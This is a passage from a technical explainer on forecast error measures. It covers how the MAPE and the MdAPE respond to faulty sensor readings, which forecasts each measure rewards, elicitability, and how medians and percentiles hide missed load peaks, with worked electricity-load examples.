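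In practice, an evaluator knows the recorded APEs but not the true median. Horowitz and Manski show that if at most a share $\lambda$ of the readings is false, the true median lies between the $0.5(1-\lambda)$ and $0.5(1+\lambda)$ quantiles of the recorded APEs. If $\lambda$ is 20%, these are the 40th and 60th percentiles.

A longer test reduces the median's sampling error but doesn't remove this uncertainty. Suppose the recorded APEs are spread evenly from 0 to 25% and one reading in five is false. The forecaster's true APEs may range from 0 to 20%, with faults producing all the higher values, or from 5 to 25%, with faults producing all the lower ones. The true median is 10% in the first case and 15% in the second, but both give the same distribution of recorded APEs, so more readings can't distinguish them. The recorded MdAPE is 12.5% in both cases, and the two true medians are the 40th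 and 60th percentiles of the recorded APEs. Altschuler and colleagues use a similar construction.

Knowing the kind of fault narrows the range. If the false readings are all drop-outs, they can only have raised the median, so the true value lies between the lower limit and the computed MdAPE. For the 100 hours with five drop-outs, the range is about 10.0 to 10.7%.

The shift can occasionally change a ranking, even when all forecasters are scored against the same drop-outs. Altschuler and colleagues remark that if the same contamination affects all candidates, their observed medians keep the order of the true ones, but this is not true in general. Suppose forecaster A has an APE of 8% in 51 of 100 hours and 30% in the other 49, while forecaster B has an APE of 12% every hour. Their true medians are 8% and 12%. Five drop-outs, three of them in hours when A's APE was 8%, leave only 48 APEs of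 8%, so A's MdAPE rises to 30% while B's stays at 12%. The order is safe if one forecaster has the lower APE at every percentile. If the two distributions cross near the middle, even a small share of contamination can reverse the order.

### When faults favour easy or hard hours

The limits in the table describe the forecaster's performance in the good hours. They apply to all hours only if faults occur independently of how hard an hour is to forecast. Horowitz and Manski call sampling "contaminated" when this independence holds and "corrupted" when it is not guaranteed.

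The limits widen if false readings do not occur independently of forecast accuracy. If drop-outs occur in the hours that the forecaster gets right, each one removes an APE from the lower half and adds one to the upper half. In general, the observed median can lie anywhere between the $0.5-\varepsilon$ and $0.5+\varepsilon$ quantiles of the true APEs. With 20% false readings, the range is the 30th to the 70th percentile rather than the 37.5th to the 62.5th. The maximum shift in percentiles is $2(1-\varepsilon)$ times as large as under independence, which is less than double.

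In the 100-hour example, the MdAPE is 11.1% instead of 10.7% if the five drop-outs occur in the hours with the smallest errors. If they occur in the five hours with the largest errors, it stays at 10.1%, because those APEs were already above the median.

Either could happen at a real site. Ice may disable a wind sensor in the same storms that upset the forecast, in which case false APEs replace large true ones and the median hardly changes. But technicians may prefer to do maintenance on calm days, when the forecast is most accurate, and then false APEs replace small true ones. An evaluator who has a log of outages can check whether they cluster at certain hours or in certain weather. The timing matters more than the false values. Altschuler and colleagues consider an adversary who deliberately corrupts the data, and find that one who knows all the values but can't choose which to corrupt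 is no harder to deal with than one who knows none of them.

In this case, we can infer from the recorded APEs only that the true median lies between their $0.5-\lambda$ and $0.5+\lambda$ quantiles. For the 100 hours with five drop-outs, these quantiles are 9.4% and 11.6%. This range contains the true median of 10.1%, and calculating the range requires no assumption about which hours failed.

### Drift and stuck sensors

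The median limits the damage only when most readings are right. A badly calibrated sensor makes every reading wrong, if only slightly. If the meter in the 100-hour example reads 5% too low throughout, it records 47.5 kW instead of 50, and both the MAPE and the MdAPE rise from 10.1% to 15.9%. This 5.8-point rise in the MdAPE is much larger than the 0.6-point change caused by the five extreme drop-outs.

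If the meter reads 5% too high, the forecaster appears better than it is, because its forecasts are also too high. The MAPE falls to 6.0% and the MdAPE to 4.9%. Slow drift works in the same way once it has affected most of the test period. No summary of the APEs can correct either error, so the sensor has to be compared with a reference instrument.

A stuck sensor causes a different problem by favoring forecasts that do not change. The naive forecast matches a stuck record exactly, so its APE is 0% during the fault. If its APEs range evenly from 0 to 20% while the sensor works, and the sensor is stuck for a fifth of the test, the MAPE falls from 10% to 8% and the MdAPE from 10% to 7.5%. In this case, the median is slightly more misleading than the mean.

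The same fault makes a better forecaster look worse. Suppose its true APEs range from 0 to 16%, and the real load moves far enough during the fault that its forecasts miss the stuck value by more than 16%. Its MdAPE rises from 8% to 10%, which puts it behind the naive forecast. The MAPE also ranks it behind, at 9.6% or more against 8% for the naive forecast. More complex models may share the naive forecast's advantage, since Hewamalage and colleagues observe that they also mostly follow the last value on series resembling a random walk.

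If the sensor is stuck for more than half of the test, the naive forecast's MdAPE is zero. Statisticians conventionally say that a measure of spread has broken down when it falls to zero, which can take very few changes to the data. In an example from Davies and Gather, five of eleven numbers are equal, and changing a sixth to the same value reduces the median distance from the median to zero. Similarly, if a forecast already matches a coarse or slow-moving record exactly in nearly half of the hours, a short stuck spell is enough to bring its MdAPE to zero. A suspiciously low MdAPE is therefore as good a reason to inspect the data as a suspiciously high MAPE.

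False readings can also distort the median if they reach the forecaster. If the load is a steady 50 kW and each forecast is the average of the last 24 hourly readings, one spike to 5,000 kW raises the next 24 forecasts to about 256 kW, each with an APE of over 400%. With one such spike every 40 hours, only 2.5% of readings are false, but 60% of the APEs exceed 400%, so the MdAPE does too. These errors are real, since the load was 50 kW and the forecast was about 256 kW. Whether they should count depends on whether the forecaster will receive uncleaned data in use. The contamination share covers only the actuals, so it doesn't show how many forecasts were affected by false inputs.

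### One dead sensor in ten

Faults often come in clusters. If 10% of readings are contaminated, each of ten meters may misread one hour in ten, or nine may work perfectly while the tenth has failed completely. The pooled APEs look much the same in both cases, but evaluators often score each sensor first and then combine the scores, and the two cases can then give very different results.

Suppose ten meters each cover the 100 hours from the example. Nine correctly record 50 kW, and the tenth records 0.5 kW throughout. The MdAPE is 10.1% for each working meter and 10,910% for the faulty one. The table also gives the breakdown point of each way of combining the meters' results, as a share of all 1,000 readings.

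| Summary | One dead meter in ten | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 1,000 APEs | 11.2% | 50% |
| Mean of the ten medians | 1,100% | 5% |
| Median of the ten medians | 10.1% | 25% |

When all the readings from one meter are false, the mean of the medians is 1,100%, the same as the plain MAPE of the pooled readings. That meter's median is also false, and it dominates the average. False readings in 50 of the 100 hours at a single meter, or 5% of all readings, are enough to break this summary. The median of the medians breaks when five of the ten meters each have 50 false hours, or 25% of all readings. It does better than the pooled median when one meter is dead, but fewer false readings can break it. If the 100 false readings are instead scattered evenly, ten to each meter, the pooled median, the mean of the medians and the median of the medians are all about 11%.

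When a user passes several series at once, sktime returns the mean of their medians by default. Its documentation gives an example in which two series have medians of 0.143 and 1.0, as ratios, and the function returns 0.571. The documentation describes the measure as more robust to outliers, which is correct for a single series. But a user with ten meters, one of them dead, would get 1,100% by default. An option returns the separate medians instead.

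Listing each meter's error separately is usually better, because each combined figure hides something. Hewamalage and colleagues note that medians across series reduce the influence of outlying series, while the arithmetic mean reveals that such series exist. The median of the medians, 10.1%, is correct for the nine working meters but doesn't show that the tenth has failed. It also isn't evidence of forecast accuracy at the tenth site, which may well be harder to predict. A list of all ten errors, nine near 10% and one near 11,000%, shows which meter a technician should check.

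Outliers that cluster in time have the same effect on a single meter. If a meter is dead for one week of a ten-week test, the MdAPE over the whole period may be only about 11%, but the score for that week is meaningless. This matters to anyone who compares the forecaster's performance from week to week or looks for a seasonal pattern in its errors, because the contamination share is 100% in that week and zero in the other nine.

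## Which forecasts each measure rewards

People often choose forecasts and train forecasting models to score well on an error measure. The MAPE and the MdAPE reward different forecasts, even when the sensor works perfectly.

### One uncertain hour, several best forecasts

At best, a forecaster knows the probability distribution of the next reading. A single forecast reduces this distribution to one number, and the number with the lowest expected error depends on the error measure.

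The mean of the distribution is the best forecast under squared error, and the median is the best under absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly increases the absolute error for every outcome below it and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above it. This lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the expected error is smallest at the median.

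Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, uses a six-sided die to illustrate the problem. The best forecast of the next roll is 3.5 under squared error and anything from 3 to 4 under absolute error, but under the MAPE it is 2. Always forecasting 2 gives an expected APE of 51.7%, compared with 71.0% for always forecasting 3.5.

### Why the MAPE rewards low forecasts

The argument for the median needs only one change. Raising the forecast by a small amount $\delta$ now changes the APE by $\delta/y$ (as a ratio), so an outcome of 1 counts six times as much as an outcome of 6. If $p(y)$ is the probability density of a positive actual, the best forecast $f$ balances the weighted probability on either side:

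$$\int_0^{f} \frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy = \int_f^{\infty} \frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy$$

The forecast that minimizes the expected absolute percentage error is the median after weighting each outcome by 1/actual. For a fair six-sided die, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to 2.45. Rolling a 1 has 41% of the total weight, and a 1 or a 2 together have 61%, so the weighted median is 2.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) derives this result from a general theorem about weighted errors and calls the weighted median the (−1)-median. It is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower, as *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes. This was one reason the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many teams, scored single forecasts by absolute error. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*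 (2020) warns that the MAPE encourages "obscure and difficult to interpret" forecasts rather than means or medians.

### The best forecast under the MdAPE

The literature on optimal forecasts does not appear to cover the MdAPE, so the following derivation is original. It assumes that actuals are positive and that the evaluator scores many hours with the same distribution. For a ratio $r$ below 1, the APE is at most $r$ exactly when

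$$\frac{f}{1+r} \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{f}{1-r}$$

The MdAPE is the smallest $r$ for which this interval holds half the probability. The upper end divided by the lower end is $(1+r)/(1-r)$, which depends on $r$ but not on the forecast. To get the lowest MdAPE, the forecaster should therefore find the interval from $a$ to $b$ that holds half the probability and has the smallest ratio $b/a$. On a logarithmic scale, this is the shortest such interval. Setting $a = f/(1+r)$ and $b = f/(1-r)$ then gives

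$$f = \frac{2ab}{a+b} \qquad\qquad \text{MdAPE} = \frac{b-a}{b+a}$$

The best forecast is thus the harmonic mean of the two ends, which is always below their midpoint.

### A lognormal load

Suppose the load is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution with median $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The median load is then $\exp(m)$. The mean is higher, at $\exp(m + \sigma^2/2)$, because the distribution has a long upper tail.

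For the MAPE, write $u = \ln y$. Weighting by $1/y$ multiplies the bell curve by $e^{-u}$, which moves it down by $\sigma^2$ without changing its shape:

$$e^{-u}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-m+\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The best forecast is therefore $\exp(m-\sigma^2)$. For the MdAPE, the shortest interval that holds half of a bell curve is centred on its peak and runs from $m - 0.6745\sigma$ to $m + 0.6745\sigma$. The harmonic mean of the corresponding loads is

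$$f = \frac{\exp(m)}{\cosh(0.6745\,\sigma)}$$

where $\cosh z = (e^z + e^{-z})/2$. The table gives each best forecast as a percentage of the true median.

| σ | Middle half of the actuals | Squared error (mean) | MdAPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 to 107% | 101% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 84 to 118% | 103% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 71 to 140% | 113% | 95% | 78% |
| 1 | 51 to 196% | 165% | 81% | 37% |

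When the load is easy to predict, all the measures reward nearly the same forecast. As uncertainty grows, the best forecasts differ more, and the MAPE's falls fastest. In Kolassa's example, where $m = \sigma = 1$, the best forecasts are about 4.5 under squared error, 2.7 under absolute error and 1.0 under the MAPE. The formula for the MdAPE gives 2.2.

The incentives also differ in strength. Suppose the median load is 50 kW and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Four possible forecasts then have these long-run scores:

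| Forecast | MAPE | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 38.9 kW (best for the MAPE) | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| 47.3 kW (best for the MdAPE) | 41.3% | 32.5% |
| 50.0 kW (true median) | 43.4% | 32.7% |
| 56.7 kW (true mean) | 50.5% | 34.7% |

A forecaster who reports the true median has a MAPE five percentage points above the lowest achievable, but an MdAPE only 0.2 points above the lowest achievable. In a test of a few hundred hours, a difference as small as 0.2 points would be indistinguishable from random variation.

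### When the MdAPE rewards high forecasts

The MdAPE can favour high forecasts as well as low ones. Suppose the load is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80 kW, so the mean and median are both 50 kW. Any 30 kW interval within that range holds half the probability, and the highest one, from 50 to 80 kW, has the smallest ratio between its ends. The forecast with the lowest MdAPE is therefore 61.5 kW.

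| Forecast | MAPE | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 40 kW (best for the MAPE) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50 kW (mean and median) | 37.2% | 27.7% |
| 61.5 kW (best for the MdAPE) | 49.9% | 23.1% |

For this load, the two measures reward forecasts on opposite sides of the true median. The best forecast under the MdAPE can't differ from the median by more than the MdAPE itself, because any interval that holds half the probability must contain the median. This load reaches that limit, with an MdAPE of 23.1% and a best forecast 23.1% above the median. The limit applies when all the scored hours have the same distribution, or differ only in scale.

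*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a less artificial example, a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a long upper tail. The forecast that minimizes the MAPE is 0.693, about a third of the mean. The forecast that minimizes the MdAPE, using the same derivation as before, is about 1.70, just above the median of 1.678.

The commentary also shows that forecasts tailored to the MAPE do not add up to the best MAPE forecast of the total. For two independent quantities of this kind, the separate best forecasts sum to 1.386, but the best forecast of their sum is 2.674, almost twice as much. If an operator tuned forecasts for two feeders and their substation to the MAPE, the feeders' forecasts would sum to far less than the substation's. Forecasts of the mean always add up, so the commentary recommends squared error for such hierarchies.

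### Which direction the MAPE penalizes

The MAPE penalizes high forecasts more heavily than low ones, as Armstrong and Collopy say. Hyndman and Koehler's 2006 paper says instead that the heavier penalty falls on positive errors. In forecasting, an error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman admits that the 2006 paper had it the wrong way round, probably because he and Koehler were thinking of a forecast that is too large as a positive error.

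The post illustrates the asymmetry of the MAPE with an example from Makridakis. If the actual is 150 and the forecast is 100, the APE is 33%, but if the values are swapped, it is 50%. The MAPE is symmetric in another sense, since forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an APE of 10% when the actual is 100.

These statements are compatible because one applies when the actual is fixed and the other when the forecast is fixed. For a given actual, forecasts that miss by the same amount in either direction have equal APEs. But a forecaster has to commit to one number before knowing the actual. With a forecast of 50 kW, an actual of 30 kW gives an APE of 67% and an actual of 70 kW gives 29%, so the APE for forecasting 20 kW too high is more than twice the APE for forecasting 20 kW too low. The formula therefore creates an incentive to forecast low, whether or not APE is called symmetric. Hyndman finds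 the debates over symmetry not particularly useful, because whether symmetry matters depends on the problem.

### Choosing between forecasters

R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) points out that these results matter as much when an evaluator compares finished forecasts as when a forecaster deliberately aims at a score, because an evaluator who picks the winner by some measure selects the kind of forecast that measure rewards.

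In an extreme case, Gneiting simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true mean each day, the "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The mean APE, as a ratio, is about 258,000 for the statistician, 1,396,000 for the optimist and 14,000 for the pessimist. The pessimist also has a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician forecasts the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error.

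Prices in this simulation fall close to zero so often that any fixed positive forecast has an infinite expected APE. Smaller forecasts score better, and a fourth forecaster who always predicts 10⁻¹⁰ beats the other three with a mean APE of 100%. For the MdAPE, the derivation gives a best forecast of about $0.47\,\sigma_t^2$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the day's true mean. This is close to the true median of $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$.

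Low forecasts can also have the lowest MAPE when no actual value is near zero. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) reports that choosing methods by MAPE systematically favors those whose predictions are too low. The paper's simulations multiply each value by a random factor, so the scatter grows with the level. In these simulations, the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual values was far better than the MAPE for choosing a model.

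The lognormal load shows how large this effect can be. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a true median of 50 kW, a forecaster who always predicts 30 kW has a MAPE of 42.2%, lower than the 43.4% of one who predicts the true median. The MdAPE ranks them correctly, with 43.0% for the low forecaster and 32.7% for the other.

*Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* found the same tendency in real data when comparing methods of combining several analysts' stock price forecasts into one. Methods that always gave a result below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors. When the error was divided by the forecast instead of the actual price, methods that gave higher results ranked higher. Neither result helps much in deciding which method an investor should use.

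### Drop-outs move the target

False readings can change which forecast is best, as well as the score of a given forecast. Take the lognormal load with a median of 50 kW and $\sigma = 0.5$, and suppose one record in twenty is a drop-out to 0.5 kW, at unpredictable times. Under the MAPE, each drop-out has a weight of 1/0.5, a hundred times the weight of a 50 kW reading. The drop-outs are 5% of the records but have 82% of the total weight, so the weighted median, which is the best forecast under the MAPE, falls from 38.9 kW to 0.5 kW.

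The MAPE is therefore lowest when the forecast for every hour is 0.5 kW, the broken meter's reading. This forecast has a MAPE of about 94%, while 38.9 kW, the best forecast for a working meter, has about 421%. Forecasting 0.5 kW minimizes the MAPE once just over 1% of readings are faulty. The MdAPE's best forecast only moves from 47.3 to 47.0 kW, because the shortest interval only has to widen enough to hold 52.6% of the good readings instead of 50%.

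Training a model by minimizing the MAPE on uncleaned history is risky. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* shows that this is equivalent to minimizing absolute error with each reading weighted by one divided by its absolute value. A few near-zero drop-outs can then outweigh thousands of good readings. The resulting model may score very well on a test period with the same fault but be useless for running a substation.

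### No score for a single hour

The general statistical theory of which forecasts an error measure rewards starts from a *scoring function*, a penalty that depends on one forecast and one actual value. The overall score is the average of these penalties. A scoring function is *consistent* for a feature of a distribution, such as the mean, if forecasting that feature always gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly consistent* if every other forecast gives a higher one. A feature is *elicitable* if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it.

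Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) lists the APE as strictly consistent for the (−1)-median. Gneiting argues that an evaluator should either announce the scoring function in advance or name the feature to be forecast and use a scoring function consistent for it. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Kolassa's *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) argues that anyone who evaluates by several measures needs a separate forecast for each.

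The MdAPE does not fit this theory because it is a median of penalties, not an average. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) notes that, in its framework, the MdAPE can be defined only by a formula for the whole set of forecasts. A small example shows that no scoring function, averaged in the usual way, rewards the same forecasts as the MdAPE.

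No scoring function rewards the same forecasts as the MdAPE. Suppose a forecaster has two theories about the next hour. One is that the load will be exactly 47.3 kW, and the other is that it is lognormal with a median of 50 kW and $\sigma = 0.5$. The MdAPE's best forecast is 47.3 kW under either theory. If a scoring function rewarded the same forecasts, 47.3 kW would have the lowest expected penalty under both theories, and therefore under any weighted mixture of them. But if the forecaster gives the first theory a 40% chance and the second 60%, the MdAPE's best forecast is 49.7 kW, because the shortest interval on a log scale that holds half the probability runs from 45.0 to 55.5 kW.

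Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove a related result in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*. They show that the shortest interval with a given probability is not elicitable for practically relevant classes of distributions, but that the *modal interval*, the interval of a fixed length that holds the most probability, is. This suggests a measure that keeps much of the MdAPE's character and fits the theory of elicitability. An evaluator can fix a tolerance in advance, say 10%, and count the hours with a larger APE. Each hour then has its own penalty of 0 or 1, so the best forecast for that hour does not depend on the other hours.

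Under the MdAPE, the best forecast for an hour depends on the other hours in the test. If the MdAPE over the whole test is $r$, an hour affects it only through whether its own APE is above or below $r$. For a lognormal hour, the forecast most likely to have an APE below $r$ is the hour's median multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Suppose half the hours have $\sigma = 0.1$ and half have $\sigma = 0.5$. The lowest possible MdAPE is then 12.7%, and the best forecast in every hour is 0.8% below that hour's median. If the test contained only the hours with $\sigma = 0.5$, their best forecast would be 5.4% below the median, even though the forecaster would know no more or less about them.

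This objection matters more when the load is more uncertain. With an MdAPE of 10%, the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.995, so a forecaster of roughly lognormal loads gains almost nothing by reporting anything other than the median. For loads like the one spread evenly from 20 to 80 kW, the gain is nearly five percentage points.

The choice of measure also affects training. Most methods for fitting a model add up a penalty for each observation, and the MdAPE does not provide one. The obvious substitute is absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median. For a lognormal load, this is close to the forecast the MdAPE rewards. Kolassa takes the strict view that it makes no sense to train on one measure and evaluate on another that rewards a different forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues, however, cite empirical results in which training on a mix of error measures gave better forecasts even when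 only one of them was used in the final evaluation.

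## What the median leaves out

The size of an extreme APE has no effect on the MdAPE, whether the cause is a broken meter or a real event that the forecaster missed. In the 100-hour example, five missed surges give the same MdAPE as five drop-outs.

### Five real surges

Suppose the meter works throughout, but the load really rises to 250 kW in the same five hours. The APEs in those hours range from 76.4 to 79.6% and add up to 390 percentage points, so the MAPE is (960 + 390) / 100 = 13.5%. All five are above 20%, so the MdAPE is 10.7%. The mean absolute error nearly triples, from 5.05 to 14.55 kW.

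All three figures would be the same if the load had stayed at 50 kW and the meter had logged 250 kW by mistake. The MdAPE would then be close to the forecaster's true average error of 10.1%, and the mean absolute error would be far too high. With real surges, the mean absolute error of 14.55 kW is correct, and the MdAPE reflects almost nothing of the forecaster's performance in the five hours that mattered most.

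The MAPE reveals little more than the MdAPE, because a forecast that is too low can't have an APE of 100% or more. If the surges had reached 2,500 kW, the mean absolute error would have been 127 kW, but the MAPE would have been only 14.5%. This limit also affects comparisons between forecasters. The table adds two competitors. The first halves the original forecaster's errors in ordinary hours but misses the surges in the same way. The second is no better than the original in ordinary hours but forecasts the surges with errors of 2 to 18%.

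| Forecaster | MdAPE | MAPE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, misses the surges | 10.7% | 13.5% | 14.55 kW |
| Half the ordinary errors, misses the surges | 5.35% | 8.7% | 12.15 kW |
| Same ordinary errors, forecasts the surges | 10.1% | 10.1% | 6.05 kW |

The second forecaster scores best on both percentage measures, although it missed every surge. To make up for missing all five surges, a forecaster has to cut its errors in ordinary hours by about 35% under the MAPE but only by about 6% under the MdAPE. Under the mean absolute error, no improvement in those hours would be enough, because the missed surges alone contribute 9.75 kW.

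### The upper half of the errors

The MdAPE ignores the size of the APEs above the middle, so a forecast can be far off almost half of the time and still score well. Suppose a forecast is 5% off in 51 of 100 hours and ten times too high in the other 49. Its MdAPE is 5%, half that of the original forecaster in the example, while its MAPE is about 444%. The MdAPE is also a poor guide for tuning a model, because reducing the 49 larger errors from 900% to 6% would not change it.

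Baygin and colleagues constructed a less extreme case in their November 2026 tutorial. Model A has an absolute error of 2 in each of 100 cases. Model B has an error of 0.5 in 95 cases and 30 in the other five. The root mean squared error (RMSE) in the table is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors extra weight.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2.000 | 1.975 |
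| RMSE | 2.000 | 6.726 |
| Median absolute error | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| MAPE | 4.5% | 4.9% |

B's median error is a quarter of A's, but the two models have almost the same mean absolute error and almost the same MAPE, and these two measures rank them in opposite orders. The tutorial takes the median of errors in the data's own units, not of percentages, but B's MdAPE would also be roughly a quarter of A's, because both models predict the same 100 targets and B's error is exactly a quarter of A's in 95 of them. Which model is better depends on the consequences of an error. If an error above 10 trips a safety switch, B trips it five times and A never does.

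The same pattern occurs in forecasts of real data. *Temporal Variational Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) examines why a model's squared error rises sharply when it forecasts electricity data up to 720 steps ahead. As the distance grows, the median absolute error stays fairly stable and the mean absolute error rises only moderately. The largest errors get much worse, and a small number of them account for the jump in squared error. Someone who looked only at the median might conclude that the model forecasts about as well 720 steps ahead as over shorter distances.

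### A good score without the spikes

Averages can also hide missed spikes. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 50 data sets for large pretrained forecasting models. One example is a forecast by TimesFM 2.5, an earlier version of Google's TimesFM-3, for a sensor channel called TP2 in an industrial data set. The forecast has a mean absolute error of 1.12 and a MASE of 0.662, which looks favourable because a naive forecast typically has a MASE of 1. But the plot shows that the forecast is a smooth line that reproduces none of the distinct spikes in the data.

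Neither score is an MdAPE, so the example doesn't show what the MdAPE would have been for this forecast. It would be low if the readings between the spikes were close to the smooth line, but could be enormous if they were close to zero. Qiao and colleagues observe more generally that pretrained models tend to produce nearly flat forecasts for highly variable series, and that these forecasts can have competitive scores. They recommend looking at plots, since the score alone can't show whether a model has learned the pattern or is just predicting a safe middle value. The example is only one hand-picked test window, but it shows that replacing the median with a mean doesn't guarantee that the score will reveal missed spikes.

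### Where the peaks are the purpose

Some forecasts are needed mainly for rare hours. A flood forecaster may be right about a calm river on 350 days of the year and still be useless on the other 15. Electricity grids have similar critical hours. When a winter storm hit North America in December 2022, demand forecasts were off by up to 9%, while grid operators usually aim for no more than 3%, according to S&P Global. About 26 hours before the morning peak of 24 December, PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, forecast a load of 119,745 MW, which was 8.62% too low, according to a presentation by Sotkiewicz.

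An APE of 8.62% would be better than average in the 100-hour example, but here it meant that the forecast was more than 10,000 MW too low. Armstrong and Collopy note that percentages have no obvious implications for decisions, because losses depend on quantities and money. The APE also leaves out the direction of the error. RTO Insider's *PJM* (2026) reports that during a storm in late January 2026, PJM overestimated the load during some of its highest peaks ever. Overestimating can mean paying for unneeded power plants, while underestimating can lead to blackouts.

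A rare event has even less effect on an annual score. Suppose a grid operator's APEs are spread evenly from 0 to 3% all year, except during a 48-hour storm, when they are 9%. The storm raises the MAPE only from 1.50 to 1.54% and the MdAPE only from 1.50 to 1.51%.

Even a small error can matter when a forecast is used to trigger an alarm. If a city issues a pollution warning above 100 micrograms per cubic metre, a forecast of 95 when the actual value is 105 has an APE of 9.5% but fails to trigger the warning. A forecast of 150 when the actual value is 300 has an APE of 50% but correctly triggers it. No summary of the APEs can show how often a forecaster makes the right decision, because the APE doesn't depend on the threshold.

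### Series that are mostly quiet

If a series is quiet more than half of the time, the MdAPE may depend almost entirely on the quiet periods. A solar plant in northern Europe is dark for about 16 hours a day in December. If the software counts a correctly forecast zero as an error of 0%, the plant's MdAPE for the month is 0%, however bad the daytime forecasts are.

Leaving out the dark hours helps, but the median still gives a dim hour as much influence as a bright one. Suppose the plant delivers 5, 15, 35, 50, 50, 35, 15 and 5 kW in the eight daylight hours. If a forecast is double the actual output in the two brightest hours and within 5% of it in the other six, its MdAPE is at most 5%, although those two hours produce 48% of the day's energy.

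The MdAPE can still be infinite when demand is intermittent. In the artificial series that Ebrahim and colleagues used, about 70% of periods have no demand. Over a long test, a forecaster who always predicts some demand therefore has an infinite MdAPE, while one who always predicts zero has an MdAPE of 0% if the software counts 0/0 as zero error. Leaving out the periods with no demand makes the score finite, but then a forecaster isn't penalized for predicting demand in those periods.

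### Reporting the upper percentiles

The simplest remedy is to report a high percentile of the APEs alongside the median. The Census Bureau's *Evaluating Forecast Error in State Population Projections Using Census 2000 Counts* mentions a 1994 evaluation of county population estimates that did this, giving the median and the 90th percentile as well as the MAPE. The table applies this to the 100-hour example. Each percentile is the value at that rank, so the 99th is the second-largest error. The last row gives the same percentile for errors in kilowatts.

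| Percentile | Steady load | Five real surges to 250 kW | Five drop-outs to 0.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th (MdAPE) | 10.1% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 90th | 18.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 95th | 19.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 99th | 19.8% | 78.8% | 11,300% |
| 99th, in kW | 9.9 kW | 197 kW | 56.5 kW |

The 90th and 95th percentiles hardly change, because the surges account for only the five largest errors. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* similarly criticizes the 90th-percentile APE for sharing the weaknesses of the MdAPE. In the grid example, the storm lasts 0.55% of the year, so even the 99th percentile stays just below 3%. A percentile reveals an event only if the event takes up a larger share of the test than the share of errors above that percentile.

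Higher percentiles are also less resistant to outliers than the median. Drop-outs can push the 99th percentile to any value once they make up slightly more than 1% of the readings, compared with half for the median. In the example, five drop-outs will distort any percentile high enough to reveal five surges. An evaluator therefore has to check the readings behind a high percentile before blaming the forecaster.

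Missed peaks are easier to see when errors are measured in physical units. The surges raise the 99th percentile error to 197 kW, more than three times the value for the drop-outs, because the error at a near-zero reading can't be larger than the forecast itself. *Comparative review of hybrid forecasting models for short-term prediction* (2026) does this for building heat demand, reporting the 95th percentile of the absolute error alongside the mean absolute error and RMSE.

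### A separate score for events

An evaluator can score events separately when they are too rare to affect a percentile of the errors. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) compares three forecasts of sea-surface temperature and sea level, using historical 10th and 90th percentiles to define extremes. The RMSE is generally higher for the extremes than for the full sample, where ordinary cases dominate, so a separate score is useful even alongside RMSE, which gives large errors extra weight. The scores also depend on the reference data. One model's error for sea-level extremes rose substantially when the evaluation switched to an independent satellite record.

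Scoring only the hours in which an extreme occurred can reward forecasters who always predict extremes. In the 100-hour example, a forecaster who predicts 250 kW every hour has no error in the five surge hours. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. One forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance about each outcome, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to that forecast every time. Over all cases, their mean absolute errors are 0.64 and 2.51, respectively. On roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

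*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even an honest forecast looks too low when it is judged only on the highest outcomes. Some of those outcomes were high partly by chance, which no forecaster could have foreseen. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by the forecast value instead of the outcome avoids this bias. An evaluator of a surge forecast should therefore check both how many actual surges the forecaster predicted and how many predicted surges happened.

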